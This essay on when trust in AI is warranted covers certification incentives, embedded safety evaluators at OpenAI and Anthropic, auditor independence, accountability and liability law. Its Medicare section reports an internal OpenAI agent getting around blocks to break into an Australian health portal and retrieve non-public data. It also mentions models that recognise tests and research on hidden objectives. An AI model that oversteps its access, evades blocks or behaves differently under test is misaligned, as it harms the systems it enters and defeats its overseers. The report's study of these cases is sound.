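Suppose a certificate of impartial recommendations brings a travel company 4 million euros a year in extra business, and the audit costs 1 million. An honest company gains 3 million by applying. A second company earns 6 million a year by steering customers to hotels that pay commission. If the audit is thorough, this company has to give up that income to pass, so it doesn't apply. But if the auditor announces its visit in advance, the company could pass by stopping the steering for a few weeks, at a cost of half a million, and then resume.

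| What the company does | Yearly cost of the certificate | Net gain if the certificate is worth €4m |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends impartially all year | €1m | €3m |
| Stops steering for good | €1m + €6m = €7m | −€3m |
| Stops steering only for the audit | €1m + €0.5m = €1.5m | €2.5m |
| The same, with a 25% chance of being caught and losing €12m | €1.5m + €3m = €4.5m | −€0.5m |

In the third row, both companies get the certificate, so the traveller can't use it to tell them apart. Unannounced checks can make it informative again. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, cheating becomes unprofitable once the loss from exposure exceeds 10 million euros. A more valuable certificate needs stronger checks. If it were worth 7 million, that loss would have to exceed 22 million. A certificate worth more than 7 million might also lead the second company to give up steering altogether, which would be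 the best result for travellers.

The absence of a certificate is weaker evidence, because a small, honest company wouldn't pay 1 million euros for an audit that would bring in only 300,000 euros of business. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues may marginalize smaller companies.

### Claims that an outsider can test

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, notably in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that disclosure does little to help people place trust well unless they can assess what is disclosed. A public 200-page technical report is useless to someone choosing a hotel. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking why. By making itself vulnerable to its customers in this way, the shop gives them evidence they can easily judge. The policy also meets Spence's condition, since it would cost a shop that sold bad socks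 much more.

Voluntary disclosure may put candid AI companies at a disadvantage to evasive ones. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that when a company documents its system's weaknesses, it gives useful material to competitors, regulators and people who want to sue it. A company that says little avoids this.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough to be shown false and open to evidence and argument. Their suggestions for supporting such claims included third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, and records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did.

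An auditor could check a travel site's claim that "commission never changes the order in which we list hotels" by rerunning 10,000 past searches with every commission set to zero and counting how many lists change. A vaguer claim, such as "we put travellers first", is not verifiable. OpenAI's promise that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers can also be tested. An outsider can compare answers on plans with and without adverts, but the plans may run different models, so a proper test would need OpenAI's help.

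The traveller couldn't carry out either test herself. She needs someone who can, and a result she can understand.

### Labels and certificates

A label is the simplest form such a result could take. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 about labels showing that an auditor had judged an AI system trustworthy. The labels significantly raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were less able to settle doubts about a system's performance.

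The survey shows that labels influence people, but not that the resulting trust is warranted. It did not compare labels on good and bad systems, so a careless certifier's label might have raised trust just as much. A label that raises trust more also does more harm when the certifier is wrong.

In a July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certification. They compare the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for good ones. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it if its competitors use the same marketing language. The paper also cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially,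 but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

The paper rates ten existing schemes, from laws and management standards to technical benchmarks. It finds that most are good at examining a company's procedures, but none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gives buyers a strong signal, and six schemes give them none. The researchers made these ratings using their own judgement of published documents.

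One proposal is to issue certificates in tiers. The lowest tier would use evidence that responsible companies already produce, and higher ones would require evidence of real benefits. For a travel assistant, that might mean showing that customers reach their meetings more cheaply or with fewer missed connections. In other fields people disagree about what counts as a benefit, so a certifier would have to choose whose view to adopt.

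Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading AI companies already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records for an independent body to verify, in reply to the objection that companies lack the means to measure all this. A small company that builds a booking tool on someone else's model is less likely to have such records. Even a large company's records may omit whatever it never tried to find out.

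Another objection is that the law should set such requirements. The paper accepts that law has more authority, but argues that certification can move faster and become almost compulsory if buyers insist on it. This happened with SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, once business customers began demanding it from suppliers. An employer choosing a travel assistant for 5,000 staff could demand certification in the same way, but an individual traveller lacks that leverage.

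### A car that passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how an official test can fail even when the testers are honest and the measurements accurate. Software in the cars detected the American emissions test, partly from how the driver steered, and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

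Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results prompted regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The deception eventually cost the company more than 30 billion euros. However, such a penalty deters cheating only if a company expects to be caught.

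The engineers programmed the cars to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Testers can respond to both problems in a similar way, by comparing behaviour in the test with behaviour in ordinary use. For example, a consumer organisation could book trips through ordinary accounts and check whether the assistant behaves as it did for the certifier. But outsiders can do this only with products on sale. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and outsiders can examine a model like that only if the company lets them in.

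### Evaluators inside AI companies

The investigation of that incident gave outsiders some access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged considerably less reliable than human researchers. Their report, published in August, still gave the public a far more detailed outside account than it would otherwise have had.

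In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company on a lasting basis. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR needs no approval to publish. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

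These terms seem better than those the companies first wanted, since Reuters had reported that week that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. They also build on earlier practice. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and its published review covered the redactions in the public version. For another review, described in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so that readers who can't check that evidence can still see how much they are taking on trust.

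Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Non-profits in the programme would use their own funding. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of Accenture.

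OpenAI published its plans on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Mother Jones reports some of the limits on their access.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds |
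| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests of alignment work | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

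These investigations are useful. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, describes a plan to study how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation, which bears directly on whether anyone should believe the results. But critics say the access falls well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

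OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Access to staff matters because employees know which tests the company abandoned and which warnings it ignored. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, assessors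 will learn less from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies also choose their evaluators, and that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a safety test doesn't work, since people may be relying on that test in the meantime.

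Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Bank examiners also have more authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss them and they work for a regulator that can order it to change. After a bad finding at an AI company, the company, its customers or a government decides what to do about it.

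### The accord and the state bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September, does little to change this because it is voluntary. It encourages AI companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The assessments fall short of Altman's earlier promise, but they might satisfy the accord's loose wording.

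Anthropic supported transparency bills in several states, including Illinois's SB 315, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. He wants compulsory rules under which qualified third parties test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency can block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks.

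SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have allowed the state's attorney general to approve private bodies that certify AI systems. Certification was to be voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it for injury or damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

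SB 813's legal defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it would also have made a false certificate more valuable. In the earlier example, adding 3 million euros in avoided lawsuits to the certificate's value would more than double the penalty needed to deter cheating. The defence would also have weakened injured people's claims, so they would have borne some of the losses from a careless audit.

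### Who checks the auditor

All these schemes face the objection that they only move trust from the AI company to the auditor. The traveller can't judge METR's methods any better than she can judge a language model. If an agency supervises the auditors, she has to trust the agency instead. O'Neill observed in her Reith Lectures that making a chain of guarantees longer doesn't improve it unless it ends with someone people can trust.

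The objection is right that trust never disappears, but some parties are easier to check than others. An auditor makes a limited number of public claims, which people can compare with what happens later. It can disclose who pays it, and a second auditor can repeat its work. If two auditors each miss 20 per cent of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent will get past both. The benefit disappears if the company withholds the same evidence from both, because they will then tend to miss the same faults.

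Auditors can also show their independence by publishing results that embarrass the company or themselves. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a Redwood Research employee, also found new vulnerabilities. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for accessing public models. But METR still needs AI companies to give it access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them even if it takes none of their money.

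There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

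AI audits are harder than measuring chimney emissions, and only a few organisations can carry them out, so assigning auditors at random may not be practical yet. Two other measures would be easier to arrange. AI companies could pay into a central fund that they don't control, and a second team could re-examine a sample of each auditor's findings.

Auditors can also be tested by giving them a system with a known fault. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. A regulator could set would-be auditors a similar exercise before anyone relied on their reports, and use the results to decide how much access an audit needs.

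## Who answers when trust fails

Even an assistant that has passed an honest audit will sometimes make mistakes, such as booking a Wednesday flight for a Tuesday meeting. The traveller then needs someone to take her complaint, explain what went wrong and refund her, and other customers need the provider to fix the fault before it affects them. If nobody is required to do these things, she bears the whole cost, and the provider may never hear about the failure. She may also feel betrayed, which makes sense only if someone failed to meet an obligation to her.

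*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how scholars in law, politics and management define accountability. Most describe a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, who can question the explanation and then judge it. In ancient Athens, for example, elected officials had to justify themselves to a public assembly ten times a year and win its confidence. Those who failed could be tried, and even exiled or executed.

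The right to ask questions matters because a first explanation is often incomplete. Cranefield and Oren imagine a robot that delivers supplies late after an earthquake and at first explains only its route. When questioned further, it says it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not asked for a new aerial survey because a rule treated its two-hour-old map as recent enough. The operator changes the rule and orders more frequent mapping. But that order postpones maintenance, and several mapping drones break down, so the operator has to answer for the remedy too.

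### People who never chose the system

The traveller at least chose her assistant. Suppose a hotel refuses her booking because its fraud-detection software flagged her name. She has never heard of the software, can't switch to a rival product, and may think the hotel is full.

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are subject, often unknowingly, to AI systems that others choose. Companies lose no customers when these people distrust their systems, so the market does little to correct bad ones. People also couldn't assess every system that affects them, because there are too many and assessing them takes expertise.

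Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust AI only as an institution, by which they mean the rules for organisations that build and use AI and the means of enforcing those rules, not the organisations themselves. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they argue that such an institution needs signs of trustworthiness that people recognise, as they recognise a doctor's white coat. It also needs officials with the power to enforce its norms, and the public must be able to see the norms being enforced, because people stop believing in rules when those who break them go unpunished.

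On this account, technical documentation should go to expert auditors outside the company. Regulators would build a body of decisions about particular systems, much like case law, and would publicly announce when they removed a harmful system. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public could reduce trust by implying that individuals have to check the systems themselves.

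Knowles and Richards make a theoretical argument and do not test it. They are probably right that experts should do the checking, but they seem to underrate how much an affected person needs an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that giving her the algorithm would not be enough. Without such an account, she could hardly have shown that the assessment was wrong. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to sue, and they acknowledge that discrimination by AI is hard to notice.

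Trust in an institution can be warranted in the same sense as trust in a system, if people would trust the institution less when its enforcement lapsed. Visible penalties help the public notice a lapse, but the number of penalties is a poor guide on its own, because a year without any could mean that companies behaved well or that nobody investigated them.

### From detection to sanction

Answering for a failure can be divided into six steps: detecting it, notifying the people affected, explaining it, letting them contest the explanation or the decision, correcting the fault or compensating them, and imposing a sanction if the conduct deserves one. This list combines several accounts of accountability, most of which focus on what happens after a failure comes to light.

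Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the first five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of failures end in a correction or compensation. A company can therefore have a generous refund policy and still leave most of its failures unrepaired, because customers don't notice them or don't know whom to ask.

Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies. For the traveller, redress would be a seat on the right flight and compensation would be money for the hotel night she lost. A sanction would penalise the provider. A guarantee of non-repetition would commit the provider to changes that prevent the same mistake, whereas a refund alone would leave the fault in place for the next customer.

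Jonathan Fox, who studies transparency in public institutions, distinguishes soft accountability from full accountability. An institution that only publishes information has neither. It is accountable in the soft sense if others can demand answers from it. Full accountability also requires that someone can impose sanctions or order compensation.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.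 Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public data.

The direct harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected that the agent had found a way around blocks telling it "no".

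OpenAI took almost eight weeks to detect the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

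That is a weak reason for saying nothing for a month. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, so anyone else who found it could presumably have used it in the meantime. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later.

OpenAI also sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government was slow too, but OpenAI had taken 83 days after the breach to send the email.

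OpenAI offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. At a parliamentary hearing in October, it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government could check the company's account by ordering a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Ordinary Australians depend on parliament for information. The minister tabled the emails after a senator requested them, but the government has not released the full report of its rapid review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

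The government did much of the repair itself. It asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It also told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

No sanction has so far followed the breach or the delay. The government's taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. In Fox's terms, the company has been accountable only in the soft sense of having to answer questions.

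The government wants to be able to do more next time, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm. Prosecutors would then presumably not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. These are still plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report. Officials are only asked to consider time limits for reporting.

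The design of a reporting duty affects whether companies obey it. Suppose a company that reports an incident faces a penalty of 2 million euros, while one that stays silent has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds 20 million. If prompt reporting reduces the incident penalty to half a million, that threshold falls to 5 million. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection of this kind. But a company that keeps no records of what its agents do will find nothing to report, so the law would also have to require companies to keep records and check them for incidents.

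### What an injured person can claim

Australia's plans concern penalties and reporting. Individuals seeking compensation must rely mostly on the law of contract, negligence and defective products, which lawmakers wrote largely without AI in mind.

The European Union updated its rules on defective products in 2024 with a new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself and has to use existing national law.

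Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, counts as a product, but free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity does not. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

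The directive also helps claimants who struggle to prove what went wrong inside complex software. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

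The traveller's most likely losses fall outside the directive, because it covers certain kinds of damage and not purely financial loss.

| What a fault in the software causes | Does the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Navigation software sends her the wrong way up a road and she is injured | Yes |
| An assistant permanently erases her private photographs | Yes |
| A companion app causes her a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
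| An assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date | No |
| She misses her meeting and loses a client | No |
| An assistant steers her to a dearer hotel that pays commission | No |

For the last three, she would have to rely on contract law, consumer law or proof that someone was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims fall largely under national law.

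A Canadian case shows how contract and negligence law can still protect a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

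Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it supports treating an assistant's promise as its provider's.

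Courts have had less chance to decide cases of serious harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. A settlement may compensate a family, but it gives the public no finding on whether the design was defective or what the company should have done.

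### When several companies are involved

OpenAI built and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and Air Canada sold the ticket its chatbot described. In many other cases, the responsible party is harder to identify. Suppose the platform that supplies hotel prices to the traveller's assistant switches from euros to dollars without notice. The language model misreads the new format, and the firm that built the booking tool has no check that would catch the error. The traveller pays too much, and the platform, the model's developer and the booking tool's developer can each plausibly blame the other two.

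The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. Cranefield and Oren note that when a group acts together, it can be difficult or even impossible to establish who was responsible for a failure. The traveller would struggle to do so because the evidence is in the records of three companies, and she has a contract with only one.

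Dividing liability equally can leave every company too careless. Suppose an AI system's mistakes cost customers 900,000 euros a year, and any one of the three companies responsible could prevent them with a check costing 400,000. If each has to pay a third of the losses, the check would save it only 300,000, so none of them has a reason to introduce it alone. If one company is liable for the whole amount, it will pay for the check or pay another company to do it for less.

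Managers often deal with a similar problem by letting several people share a task but making only one accountable for it. For a consumer product, the seller seems the best one to hold accountable, because the user can identify the seller and the seller chose the suppliers. The seller could then recover its costs from whichever supplier was at fault.

For the harms it covers, the EU directive can make the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The Florida judge also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. If only the seller is liable, a small company may be unable to pay or may lack access to the records that would show what the model did. Compulsory insurance would help cover claims, and contracts requiring suppliers to keep and share records would help with access.

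### Arrangements that expect failure

Distrust can be useful. Contracts, insurance and inspections can increase trust, but they are all designed for the possibility that someone will fail or behave badly.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses software to estimate a customer's risk of future illness and raises her premium accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the software and its estimates are never too high, the customer has reason to distrust this use of it, because the insurer would profit from overestimates.

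If the estimates are sound, her distrust is reasonable given her evidence, but the software does not warrant it. Paaßen and colleagues describe healthy distrust as a partly rational, partly emotional sense that something is not right about how people are using a system. That definition is loose, since prejudice can feel the same. They suggest a partial test, asking what a person trusts when she distrusts something else. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis because it contradicts her experience of the disease has a better basis for distrust than someone who merely dislikes computers.

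They also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A company that decides to use an AI system takes a risk, but the people it assesses face a danger they did not choose. Luhmann links trust only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to expect the insurer's customers to trust the software. Knowles and Richards also start from people's lack of choice. They hope for institutions good enough that the public can live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI, whereas Paaßen and colleagues want people to remain critical.

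Individual distrust has limits. Psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review suggests that a distrustful mindset helps people in unusual situations and makes them more sensitive to misinformation, but also leads them to reject correct information. Many people lack the knowledge or time to distrust selectively. Others can't act on their distrust because, for example, they have to accept a system's decisions to receive welfare. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that institutions or regulation will often be needed instead.

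Lawmakers often require a person to oversee an AI system, but the legal scholar Johann Laux points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that this person may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies have long dealt with similar doubts about officials by limiting their terms, making them give reasons and letting courts review what they do. Laux proposes similar principles for the people who oversee AI.

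Suppose the travel provider employs someone to approve every payment above 500 euros, and pays her for each one she processes. Even if she is honest, she will probably approve almost everything. Following Laux, the provider could make her record her reasons for approving payments, have a colleague in another department re-examine a sample, and let customers appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

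Such arrangements also reduce the conflict between the two positions. If inspectors and courts are suspicious on the public's behalf, most people can be less suspicious themselves. The public still needs to distrust the inspectors somewhat, but journalists and opposition politicians can do much of that on its behalf.

### Whether liability makes trust unnecessary

Someone might object that liability replaces trust and so can't support it. If the traveller is sure to get her money back, she doesn't need to trust the provider. And if the provider behaves well only because it fears a lawsuit, its good conduct is no evidence that it deserves her trust.

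The first part of the objection is right only where compensation is certain and complete. Suppose a wrong ticket costs her 500 euros, a claim succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and making it takes 50 euros' worth of her time. On average she recovers 250 euros, after subtracting the value of her time, and loses the other 250. Moffatt waited over a year for his money, and no payment could bring back Garcia's son. Liability therefore reduces what people stand to lose, but they still have to trust someone with a good deal.

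The second part has some experimental support. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people who cooperated under binding contracts tended to credit the contract for the other side's cooperation, and so developed less trust in each other. A strict liability law could similarly make it harder for customers to tell which companies would treat them well even if the law didn't require it.

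But most customers don't need to know this. On Hawley's account, a company that keeps its commitments is trustworthy even if it keeps them to avoid a fine. The traveller can reasonably trust a provider to look after her money if a law makes neglect expensive and someone enforces it. She should not assume the provider would behave as well in a country without such a law.

A sanction can also be too small to support trust. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, perhaps because parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. A large AI company might likewise treat a modest penalty for late notification as a normal cost of running its tests.

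## What current frameworks require and leave undefined

Official guidelines and laws on AI mostly list the properties a good system should have. Together they touch on all five conditions for warranted trust, but they rarely specify who should trust whom to do what. The traveller therefore couldn't learn from them what they require of her booking assistant.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. One member, Thomas Metzinger, rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI", but the guidelines have influenced European policy since. They describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. People must be able to oversee a system and keep control of their own decisions. The system must be technically robust and safe, handle personal data properly, be transparent,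 and treat people fairly. It should also benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for the system.

Competence falls under technical robustness, which requires a system to behave reliably as its developers intend. Accountability includes audits and accessible ways for people to get redress. Alignment with the user gets less attention. Under the guidelines, systems should not deceive or manipulate people, and developers should watch for imbalances of power between businesses and consumers. But the guidelines don't require a travel company to put its customers' interests ahead of its hotel commissions.

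Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), finds it striking that the EU's regulatory framework never defines trust. He also considers the framework slightly circular, because in effect it calls AI regulation trustworthy because the EU has taken charge of it. The criticism about the missing definition fits the EU's later legislation better than the guidelines, whose glossary defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. The glossary adds that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends trust to everyone involved in building and running a system. However, the guidelines' seven requirements make little use of this definition, and none deals with a provider's benevolence.

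The guidelines also contain questions for developers to ask about their own systems. Some cover concerns that were later raised about induced trust, such as whether a system encourages people to become attached to it and whether it makes clear that its social interaction is simulated. Other questions lack a standard. For example, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes a question about whether developers can measure if their system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Developers have to decide how many inaccurate predictions are acceptable.

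### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics.

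NIST's approach to competence resembles the contracts that Jacovi and colleagues describe. To validate a system, an organisation has to confirm with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST also accepts that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, for instance when a technique that protects privacy makes a system less accurate, and that the right balance depends on the context.

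NIST's framework does not specify how much risk an organisation should tolerate. One travel company might accept one wrong booking in ten and another only one in 10,000, and both could follow NIST's process faithfully.

The framework covers four of the five conditions to some extent. Besides validation, it recommends that independent assessors, or staff who didn't build the system, help evaluate it. It also recommends monitoring after release, plans for managing changes, and ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes. It largely omits the other condition, alignment with the user, because none of the seven characteristics concerns whose interests a system serves.

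In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy can therefore change with a government's priorities.

### What the EU AI Act requires

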